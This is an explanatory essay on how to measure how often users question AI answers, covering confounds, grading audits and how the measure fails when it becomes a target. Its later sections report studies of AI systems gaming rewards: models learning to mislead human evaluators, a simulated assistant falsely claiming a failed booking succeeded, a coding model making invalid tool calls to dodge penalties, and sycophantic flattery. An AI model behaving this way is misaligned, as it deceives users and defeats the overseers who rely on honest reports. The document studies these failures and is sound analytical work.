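The scrutiny rate has many confounds, which are things other than users' trust that move it. For example, if people clicked a verification button instead of asking an assistant for its source, the rate would fall even though they trusted the assistant as much as before. Analysts can remove some confounds by comparing similar cases. But to learn whether users doubt the answers that are wrong, someone has to find out which answers those are.

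### How the average can fall while both parts rise

Users question technical answers and factual information more often than drafts, so the scrutiny rate rises when people bring an assistant more technical problems and falls when they bring more writing tasks. The following invented example has only those two kinds of task.

| | Technical share of replies | Technical answers scrutinised | Writing share of replies | Writing answers scrutinised | Overall rate |
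|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Year two | 20% | 44% | 80% | 12% | 18.4% |

Users became more likely to question both kinds of reply, but the overall rate fell by about a quarter. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happened because writing, which users seldom question, grew from half of the replies to four fifths.

The mix of tasks changes in real life too. Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by 65,689 US adults in an opt-in panel. A model sorted the conversations into 28 subjects. Questions about schoolwork rose in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving, fell by half over the winter break and declined again in the summer. The mix also changed during the day. Work peaked mid-morning, at about one conversation in nine, and health peaked at around 5 and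 6 am, at about one in eight.

A developer who released a new model in mid-December would therefore be comparing weeks full of schoolwork with weeks that had half as much. If students question homework answers less than other people question theirs, the scrutiny rate would rise over Christmas regardless of the new model. Comparing January with the previous January controls for the school calendar, but not for other changes during the year.

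In the same panel, users asked for evidence in only 0.22 per cent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 per cent. In 80 per cent of the cases where they disputed an answer, they were asserting a view they already held. A surge of political questions before an election would probably lower the rate of checking, and many of the challenges it added would reflect users' convictions more than the assistant's errors.

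Slower shifts in use can be just as large. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, seeking information grew from 14 to 24 per cent of use, while writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent. Suppose users scrutinise 35 per cent of answers to information requests, 10 per cent of writing and 25 per cent of everything else. This change in use alone would then raise the overall scrutiny rate from 21 to almost 24 per cent.

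### Stakes, accuracy and expertise

Higher stakes should raise the rate, since a check is more useful when an error would do more harm. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9 per cent of people said they double-check AI answers when the subject is important or high stakes. In their experiment, which assigned topics at random, participants rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than answers about gardening or physics, and the difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. High stakes may therefore raise the false-alarm rate (f) along with the hit rate (h).

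Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle AI errors and found no study that varied the subject matter. The experiment by Warren and colleagues came out a few months later, but it measured ratings, not checks. People also do most of their checking outside the chat. A patient worried about a dose may call a pharmacist and type nothing, so the scrutiny rate could rise much less than checking does.

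A more accurate model lowers the scrutiny rate if users question wrong answers more often than right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that errors also become harder to detect as models improve, because the output looks more convincing. That would reduce h and lower the rate further. A falling rate could therefore mean both that the model makes fewer errors and that users miss a larger share of those that remain.

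The effect of expertise is less obvious. Experts should notice more errors, which raises the rate, but they should also raise fewer false alarms, which lowers it. Right answers are far more common than wrong ones, so false alarms affect the rate more. If an assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time, beginners who scrutinise 50 per cent of its wrong answers and 15 per cent of its right ones have a scrutiny rate of 18.5 per cent. Experts who scrutinise 90 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones have a lower rate, 13.5 per cent, even though they are better at telling the two apart.

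People also differ in how readily they check answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three and wrong about three, chosen at random. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they verified an answer depended mainly on views they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people always checked and others never did. If users of a real product are like this, a new group of customers could change its scrutiny rate more than a new model would.

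### People and answers that drop out of the count

Users who leave can change the scrutiny rate as much as new users can. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study imagined getting a wrong answer that the chatbot had labelled as high confidence, and said, "I would probably not use AI again." Suppose a product has 200 sceptics who question half of its answers and 800 other users who question a tenth, all equally active. The scrutiny rate is 18 per cent. If a bad error drives away half of the sceptics, the rate drops to 14.4 per cent, although the remaining users behave as before. If some of the other 800 got bored and left instead, the rate would rise.

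Answers also drop out, because Biswas and Lin exclude any that nobody replied to, as anyone who labels replies must. Many conversations are short, and the typical Perplexity conversation in their data contains only one answer with a reply.

If 1,000 answers contain a checkable claim, 600 of them get an eligible reply, and 150 of those replies are checks or challenges, the scrutiny rate is 25 per cent. If the assistant then starts giving more complete answers, and 100 satisfied users leave instead of asking for something else, the rate rises to 30 per cent, because the same 150 checks and challenges are divided by 500 replies. If the users who left were instead 50 doubtful ones who searched the web rather than checking or challenging the answer in the conversation, the rate would fall to about 18 per cent. The log doesn't show which kind of user left. In the original example, the true share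 of doubted answers could be from 15 per cent, if none of the 400 silent users had doubts, to 55 per cent, if all did.

### Source links and other changes to the product

Source links could raise or lower the scrutiny rate, because they help users find errors but also make some requests for a source unnecessary. Biswas and Lin found that users more often question answers that have links, but this doesn't show what would happen if a company added links to every answer.

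Moving people from a search engine to a chatbot would probably change how they check too. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), participants verified claims differently in chat than in search. Verifying more didn't measurably improve their chance of reaching the right answer, which is another reason not to treat more checking as better.

Changes in an assistant's tone are easy to overlook. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more than participants with a neutral one did. A friendlier version of an assistant might therefore receive fewer challenges without being any more accurate.

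In a study of feedback in chat logs, Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with requests they should have refused. If a developer made its model refuse such requests, complaints would probably increase even though the model was behaving better.

### Why developers have to measure the error rate

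To separate a change in accuracy from a change in users' behaviour, analysts need the error rate of the answers that users received. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is unsafe to use a benchmark's error rate instead, even now that the best models score so highly.

Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8 per cent when four right answers were required for each of the four versions. The score of Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the five, fell from 91.2 to 63.0 per cent.

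Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores can't be used as error rates for ordinary chat. But they show that a model that rarely errs on one try can still be inconsistent. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and not on others. An auditor who reruns our applicant's question and gets the right deadline therefore can't assume that the applicant got it too, and has to grade the answer in the log.

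Error rates also vary with a model's settings and release, so a single rate for each model would miss these differences. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 per cent on the stricter measure when it reasoned at length and 63.1 per cent when it reasoned briefly. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, its score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but on questions about images it fell by only about 3 points. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of wrong or missing answers on a single try fell from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent.

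Users can't easily guess where an AI's errors are. People did worst on the mathematical and verbal questions and best on those about images, while the models did the reverse. Someone who checks an AI's answer whenever they would find the question hard may therefore check the answers that are most likely to be right.

### What each comparison can establish

The simplest remedy is to standardise by task, which means applying each year's rates to the same mix of tasks. In the invented example, the scrutiny rate rises from 25 to 28 per cent with year one's mix and from 16 to 18.4 per cent with year two's. If scrutiny had risen for one kind of task and fallen for the other, the choice of mix could have determined whether the overall rate rose or fell. Analysts should therefore choose the mix before they see the results, and also publish the rate for each kind of task.

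Standardising removes only the differences that the task labels capture. If people bring harder programming problems each year, standardising won't correct for the change, because the problems are all still labelled technical. The labels are also imperfect. Biswas and Lin assign each conversation a topic from its opening message, so they miss later changes of subject. When they had three models sort 200 conversations into their seven topics, agreement between pairs of models (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.58 to 0.69.

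Following the same users over time keeps new arrivals from affecting the scrutiny rate. It can show whether people who used the assistant in January questioned it less in June, but not why, because over those months they also gained experience, brought new tasks and probably used a newer model. Some users also left, so a study should report how much they had questioned the assistant before leaving. This method also requires linking each user's conversations over time, which raises privacy problems.

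If the scrutiny rate changes sharply on the day a new model is released, new habits are an unlikely cause, because users have had little time to learn them. But when people can choose their model, those with hard problems may switch to the new one first. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model for a few weeks would solve this. The difference between the two groups would be an effect of the release, although we still wouldn't know whether it came from fewer errors, better-hidden errors or a friendlier tone.

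Companies can randomise parts of the interface in the same way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked ChatGPT any question they liked and were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Some got valid citations, and others got citations from earlier participants' questions. A company could likewise vary the number of links in a live product, though it shouldn't give customers irrelevant ones.

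To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the scrutiny rate from 17 to 16 per cent, such a test needs about 22,000 independent replies in each group. If each conversation supplies ten replies and a fifth of the variation lies between conversations, it needs about 60,000 per group. A large product could easily supply that many.

Randomisation establishes what caused a change in the scrutiny rate, but not whether users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, explanations made users ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. A company that tested both features and looked only at the scrutiny rate might take the drop in questions as a sign that users were happier, and keep the explanations.

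### Grading answers to estimate h and f

The strongest design estimates h and f directly, by checking a sample of answers for correctness. It has four steps.

1. Draw eligible answers at random from the whole log.
2. Have graders mark each answer right or wrong without seeing the user's reply, since "Their website has the 7th" would influence them.
3. Have other people, or a classifier with known accuracy, label the replies without seeing the grades.
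4. Calculate h and f, for each kind of task if the sample is large enough.

The two imaginary assistants, systems A and B, have the same scrutiny rate, but the audit would show that only A's users can recognise errors.

The difficulty is finding enough wrong answers. To estimate h within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the audit needs

n = 1.96² × h(1 − h) ÷ 0.05²

wrong answers. The number is largest when h is 50 per cent, at about 385. If h is 80 per cent, 246 are enough, but nobody knows that in advance. The rarer errors are, the more answers the graders have to read to find 385.

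| Error rate | Answers to grade | Hours of work at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,850 | 321 |
| 5% | 7,700 | 642 |
| 2% | 19,250 | 1,604 |
| 1% | 38,500 | 3,208 |

The same sample gives a much more precise estimate of f, because most of the answers are right. At an error rate of 10 per cent, it contains about 3,465 right answers, and the margin of error for f is at most 1.7 points.

Comparing two releases requires a larger sample from each. If each estimate of h has a margin of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7. Reducing that to 5 requires about 770 wrong answers per release, which means grading 38,500 answers per release if the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time. More accurate models therefore require more grading to audit, and their errors may also be getting harder for users to notice.

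Auditors can grade fewer answers by concentrating on those that users scrutinised. If a share p of those answers is wrong, then h = S × p ÷ e. For system A, 80 of every 170 scrutinised answers are wrong, so p is 47 per cent and h is 80 per cent. But this method still requires a good estimate of e. If the auditors estimate e from a random sample of only 1,000 answers, their figure of 10 per cent has a margin of error of almost 2 points, and h could be between about 67 and 98 per cent.

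A model could also flag suspicious answers for people to grade. Auditors would still have to grade some of the answers it didn't flag and weight the results, because the errors the model misses may be the same ones users miss.

### Who decides which answers are wrong

Small grading mistakes can greatly lower the estimate of h. Suppose graders catch every error in system A's answers but also mark 3 per cent of its right answers as wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, they will count 27 right answers along with the 100 wrong ones. Users rarely questioned those 27, so the measured h falls from 80 to 65 per cent. If the assistant is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the same graders will count about 29 right answers along with 20 wrong ones, and the measured h falls to 38 per cent. An analyst would conclude that users miss most errors, even though they catch 80 per cent of them.

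Having a second person review every answer marked wrong would fix most of this, and there are few enough of them to make that practical. It wouldn't catch errors that the first grader missed. If users also miss those errors, the audit will overestimate h.

Using a model as the grader saves money. Kelly and colleagues used one, and when a model from another company reviewed the answers their grader had marked wrong, it judged only 3 per cent of them possibly right. But their grader had a reference answer for every question, and a chat log has none. Without one, a grader may make the same mistake as the assistant, for example about when the housing grant closes, particularly if both come from the same developer.

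People make mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues kept only easy questions that at least three of four human raters could solve, yet individual raters were right on 90.8 per cent of them. The raters had no search engine or calculator, and auditors should have both. Medical and legal answers also need expert auditors, who cost more than five minutes of an ordinary grader's time. All auditors have to read real conversations, so a company would need users' consent or a small authorised team.

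Many answers, such as poems or advice about whether to leave a job, have no correct version to compare with. Ibrahim and colleagues would judge these by whether the user achieved their goal, but that requires contacting users later. Auditors can instead grade the factual claims within the advice, such as the notice period in an employment contract, and report how many answers they left out. The resulting h and f then apply only to the answers that graders could check.

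Graders shouldn't have to label disputed answers right or wrong. Suppose system A gives 50 disputed answers for every 100 clearly wrong ones, and users question 30 per cent of the disputed ones. Counting those answers as wrong would reduce h from 80 to about 63 per cent. Publishing h both with and without them is better.

Gaps in the audit's sample can also bias the scrutiny rate. OpenAI notes that its public usage data exclude enterprise customers and its coding tool Codex, and so probably underrepresent business and technical tasks. Since users tend to question technical answers more, a scrutiny rate from the same data would probably be too low for OpenAI's products as a whole. Volunteers on a panel may differ from other users in how cautious they are, as well as in their tasks. The company could test for this by comparing the panel's scrutiny rate with other users' rate on each type of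 task.

Auditors should also grade some of the answers that got no reply. If those answers are wrong more often than the ones that got a reply, some users may have noticed an error and left. The higher error rate would show that the scrutiny rate leaves out users with more reason to doubt, though it wouldn't prove that any particular user had doubts.

### Planting errors in a live product

A company that planted 385 known errors could estimate h without grading thousands of answers to find wrong ones, even if its assistant rarely errs. *The Decision to Verify* did this with quiz questions, after approval from an ethics committee. As soon as each participant had given their first ratings, Warren and colleagues told them whether the chatbot had been right.

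Neither safeguard transfers well to a live product. Our applicant hasn't agreed to an experiment and could lose a grant because of a false deadline. The company could send a correction in its next message, but users who close the chat after one answer would never see it, and they are also the most likely to act on the error without checking. Deliberately deceiving users would also contradict the honesty that the scrutiny rate is supposed to help measure.

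Planting errors could also be legally risky. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website. The airline hadn't planted that error, and a company that had would presumably find it harder to defend itself.

A consenting panel is more defensible. Members could agree to receive some answers with harmless mistakes, and the company could correct each mistake before a member acts on it. But people who expect mistakes will look for them, so h and f would probably be higher than in normal use. The panel is therefore better for comparing two interfaces than for estimating how many errors ordinary users catch.

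Grading natural errors avoids the deception, but the company ought to warn users about the errors it finds. An audit of 3,850 answers might find 385 that were wrong, and some of the people who received them may be about to miss a deadline or take the wrong dose. The company can't warn these people if it has removed their identities to protect their privacy, so it should decide before the audit starts whether a restricted team will keep a way to reach them.

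## What happens when the scrutiny rate becomes a target

A company can calculate a scrutiny rate every week for far less than an audit costs, so its managers may be tempted to set a target for it. Goodhart's law, in the looser sense people now use, predicts that the rate would then tend to stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that patterns in data are likely to break down when people start using them as a means of control.

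### Hitting the target without helping users

System A, the imaginary assistant from earlier sections, has an error rate of 10 per cent, a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The table shows several ways to change its scrutiny rate, with figures per 1,000 answers.

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers scrutinised | Right answers scrutinised | Scrutiny rate | Wrong and unscrutinised |
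|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A now | 100 | 80 | 90 | 17% | 20 |
| Make every error obvious | 100 | 100 | 90 | 19% | 0 |
| Nag users into doubting right answers | 100 | 80 | 220 | 30% | 20 |
| Make more mistakes | 286 | 229 | 71 | 30% | 57 |
| Remove every error | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Hide every error | 100 | 0 | 90 | 9% | 100 |

Suppose the developer thinks a high scrutiny rate shows that users are discerning, and sets a target of 30 per cent. Even if the assistant made every error obvious, the rate would reach only 19 per cent. It could reach 30 per cent only if users questioned more right answers or the assistant gave more wrong ones.

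Nagging users meets the target if it raises the false-alarm rate (f) from 10 to about 24 per cent. Users then question 130 more right answers but still miss the same 20 errors. In practice, nagging would probably expose a few more errors, but each needless challenge also gives the assistant a chance to back down from a right answer. If users' habits stay the same, raising the assistant's error rate to about 29 per cent also meets the target, but the share of answers that are wrong and unscrutinised rises from 2 to 5.7 per cent. No developer would do this deliberately, but a less accurate release could look like progress towards the target.

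Now suppose the developer thinks a low rate shows that users are satisfied, and sets a target of 9 per cent. An assistant that made no mistakes would miss this target, because users would still question 10 per cent of its answers. It could meet the target by hiding all its errors, but 10 per cent of its answers would then be wrong and unscrutinised. Removing every error lowers the scrutiny rate to f, while hiding every error lowers it further, to (1 − e)f. Training that rewarded only a low rate would therefore favour hiding errors over fixing them, even if both were equally easy.

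To hide errors this well, the assistant would have to make its wrong answers more convincing than its right ones. If both kinds of answer were only equally convincing, users would question 10 per cent of each, and the scrutiny rate would be the same as for a perfect assistant.

An assistant could lower the scrutiny rate by sounding confident, flattering users or citing authorities without linking to them. Agreeing with users would probably lower it too, since Huang found that they push back less than half as often when the assistant agrees with them. To raise the rate, the assistant could add empty hedges or remind users to check. In the logs that Biswas and Lin studied, users checked more (a ratio of 1.23) and challenged more (1.24) when the assistant reminded them to verify. If the reminders caused the difference, they would raise a scrutiny rate of 28.7 per cent to about 33 per cent, whether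 or not the answers deserved doubt.

Citing authorities is a less certain tactic, because answers that did so drew more scrutiny in these logs. However, Biswas and Lin warn that if a transparency measure gave credit for mentioning sources, a system could raise its score just by citing experts more often.

### Four ways the measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The first, which they call regressional, arises whenever people select on an imperfect measure. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest scrutiny rate, hoping that it helps users notice errors. The winner may be better at this, but it probably also had some luck, such as users who brought more technical problems. If real differences and luck vary by equal amounts, we should expect half of the winner's lead to be luck. According to Manheim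 and Garrabrant, only an exact measure avoids this problem.

Extremal failures happen when a relationship that holds at ordinary values breaks down at unusual ones. If system A's error rate and false-alarm rate both stay at 10 per cent, each extra point on the scrutiny rate means that users scrutinise another 10 per cent of the errors. The scrutiny rate then tracks the hit rate (h) exactly, but only between 9 and 19 per cent. At 19 per cent users already scrutinise every error, so any further rise must come from more false alarms or more errors. A company that had studied only rates below 19 per cent would have no warning of this.

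In a causal failure, someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' grades, which does not improve their learning. A chatbot company could require users to send "Are you sure?" before they continue. The scrutiny rate would rise to 100 per cent, and users would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

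Adversarial failures involve other people with goals of their own. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to claim it. A product team whose bonus depended on the scrutiny rate would have a similar incentive to leave in errors that users can easily catch.

These failures differ in how much harm they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure too far is merely useless, and strong when it damages the real goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. Their proof concerns abstract distributions, but the distinction is useful here. Hiding errors is the strong case, and nagging is roughly the weak one, since it wastes time but lets no more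 errors through.

### What models learned from human approval

No published study seems to have trained a model on the scrutiny rate. The closest evidence comes from experiments that trained models on other signs of approval. The best-known of these date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve of. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised the share of answers they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but hardly raised the share that were correct.

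In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. If we treat rejecting an answer as scrutinising it, h, the share of wrong answers scrutinised, fell from 59 to about 35 per cent. An h of 35 per cent would reduce system A's scrutiny rate from 17 to 12.5 per cent and raise its unscrutinised errors from 2 to 6.5 per cent of answers.

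Nobody had told these models to mislead people. On the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. On the programming task, training rewarded them for passing two simple tests, because evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves. The models learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests, were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

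Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded a small model for positive ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

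In another scenario, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful. Even when only 2 per cent of them would reward the model for giving it, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Such behaviour would barely change a scrutiny rate. If 2 per cent of system A's users stopped questioning it altogether, the rate would fall from 17 to about 16.7 per cent. A company would need about 190,000 independent replies in each group of a randomised test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

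Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the problem too. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in that scenario, but it improved the model's test scores. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected trouble and did not use real users, so their experiments show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does.

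A real case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

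Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. If OpenAI had been aiming for a low scrutiny rate, it might well have had another reason to launch, since users probably challenge a model less often when it agrees with them.

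Users' complaints might still help improve a model, even if the number of complaints is a poor target. Liu and colleagues tested this with feedback they had found in chat logs. In one test, they trained the model Vicuna-7B towards answers that users had praised and away from answers that users had complained about. Its score stayed at 6.09 out of 10 on 80 short test questions but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on longer and harder ones.

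Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the disappointing answers using each user's feedback, then trained Vicuna-7B on the rewritten answers. This raised the score on short questions to 6.68 but lowered it on harder ones to 24.5. Training on the stronger model's new answers to randomly chosen requests, without any feedback, improved both scores, to 6.37 and 28.9. They suggest that learning to guess users' unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

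### Training on live users in 2026

Developers have since started training on users' reactions in live products. The case closest to a scrutiny target comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a randomised test, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent, and the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code.

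These results suggest a modest improvement, since users complained less and kept more of the work. But Composer also learned to avoid penalties without improving its code. At first, Cursor excluded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

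The scrutiny rate has a similar loophole, because it excludes replies to answers with no checkable claim. An assistant could lower its rate by giving vague answers whenever it was likely to be wrong. If our grant applicant asked for the deadline and the assistant replied that deadlines vary, the applicant would have no date to challenge, and their reply would not count toward the rate.

Changing what gets counted can be legitimate. Cursor trained another model, Tab, to suggest code, and reported that the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both versions had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted rose by only about 1 per cent. Programmers still benefit from seeing fewer useless suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone makes the improvement look much larger.

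Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work, because users complain when a model fails them. That is true of failures users can see, but they won't complain about a security flaw they don't notice. Cursor corrected Composer's reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits, which is a visible failure.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a live chat product whose developers add rewards based on predicted user behaviour, but rank them below a model of human preferences because the behavioural data stay noisy even after heavy filtering. This ranking should limit the damage from a bad signal, unless developers later give that signal more weight, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings.

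Another approach is to learn from what users say instead of counting how often they object. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer with and without the user's reply as input. Training then lowers the probability of words that the reply made less likely. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains, the model learns to leave out the extra words.

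This gives the model less reason to avoid complaints, but it depends on users being right. If our applicant wrote "Their website has the 7th", training could push the model towards the 7th even if the website said the 14th. An error that nobody mentions also goes uncorrected. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) adds people's recorded thoughts about why an answer disappointed them, which could reveal doubts they didn't type but would still miss errors they didn't suspect.

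### When users approve of what misleads them

Approval is an especially poor guide when people like being misled. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, the AI wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

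The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users in the risky conversations seldom pushed back or tested the AI's claims against reality, so a scrutiny rate would probably have been low where scrutiny was most needed.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when the conversation showed that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that the user's judgements or actions had been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret.

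Approval therefore fell only when people recognised the harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawn update, proposed giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This remedy has the same problem, because someone who regrets sending a message may report it a month later, but someone who still holds a false belief may remain satisfied.

The ratings don't prove that users preferred these conversations because of the risk. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious one. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from other users.

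To see whether training would make the problem worse, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the selected reply was harmful. This is better than the users' ratings might suggest, but the preference model still offered little protection. The model that labelled replies as harmful was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

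### Scored users and published rates

Users can also game the scrutiny rate if someone scores them on it. Suppose an employer sets each employee a target of 50 per cent to encourage them to question AI output. An employee who normally behaves like system A's users can reach it by typing "Are you sure?" after two fifths of the answers they would otherwise have accepted. That adds 330 checks per 1,000 answers, but only about eight of them would follow a wrong answer. Even those eight may not help, because a model that has made a mistake often confirms it when asked.

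The employee could also ask questions that the assistant is known to get wrong, then correct the answers. Disputing right answers would also raise the scrutiny rate, since a challenge counts whether or not the user is right. Counting false alarms, as Peh and colleagues do in their test, would discourage such disputes, but an employer looking at chat logs usually doesn't know which answers were wrong.

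A company that publishes its rate can improve the figure without changing its product. Changing the denominator alone can more than double the rate for the same log. The company also chooses the classifier, the dates and which conversations to exclude. After seeing the result, it can present a high rate as proof that its users think critically or a low one as proof that they trust its product.

Manheim and Garrabrant quote Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. A company has little reason to manipulate a scrutiny rate in a research paper, but it would have a strong one if the rate determined which assistant a school system or government bought.

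### Safeguards and what gets past them

The simplest safeguard is to keep the scrutiny rate out of training rewards. Developers should also keep it out of staff bonuses and decisions about which version to release, because choosing the version with the best rate is another way of optimising it. These steps don't prevent indirect pressure, since a company that trains on thumbs ratings or dissatisfied follow-ups may change the scrutiny rate without ever using it. And there is little point in collecting the rate if nobody can act on it. A reasonable compromise is to hold an audit whenever the rate changes unexpectedly in either direction, without rewarding anyone for moving it.

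Developers can also penalise known tricks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that had learned to ask useful follow-up questions in some tasks and began asking needless ones in others. Its developers penalised unnecessary questions, remarks in which the model vouched for itself, and asking or refusing instead of answering. They weighted each penalty by how well its detector matched human labels, and the number of follow-up questions fell. Such penalties cover only the tricks that someone has noticed, and a model may find others, as the booking assistant did.

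Publishing h and f, which an audit of graded answers can estimate, would expose both nagging and hidden errors. But a developer can game these figures too. Suppose system A replaced 100 of its right answers with obvious errors that every user questions. h would rise from 80 to 90 per cent and f would stay at 10 per cent, so users would seem better at telling right answers from wrong ones even though the assistant was making twice as many errors. The developer should publish the error rate as well. Even together, the three figures wouldn't show whether users who question an error go on to reject it, or whether the assistant misleads a small group of vulnerable people.

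An independent auditor could stop a company from choosing the most flattering definition or grading its own answers generously, but would still depend on the company for access to the logs and perhaps for payment. Auditors can also be fooled in the same way as users. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and after the model was trained with one of the rewards, they misjudged 58.5 per cent of its answers. The earlier estimate of grading costs assumed five minutes per answer, which may therefore be too little for difficult material, and a realistic audit could cost considerably more.

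*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends combining several measures with qualitative accounts. Interviews with users and long sessions with a new model can reveal problems that nobody thought to count, but they don't help if managers trust the numbers more. OpenAI's testers raised doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release, and the company overruled them because the other results looked good. It has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when user tests are positive, but someone at the company still has to be willing to stop a release that has good numbers.
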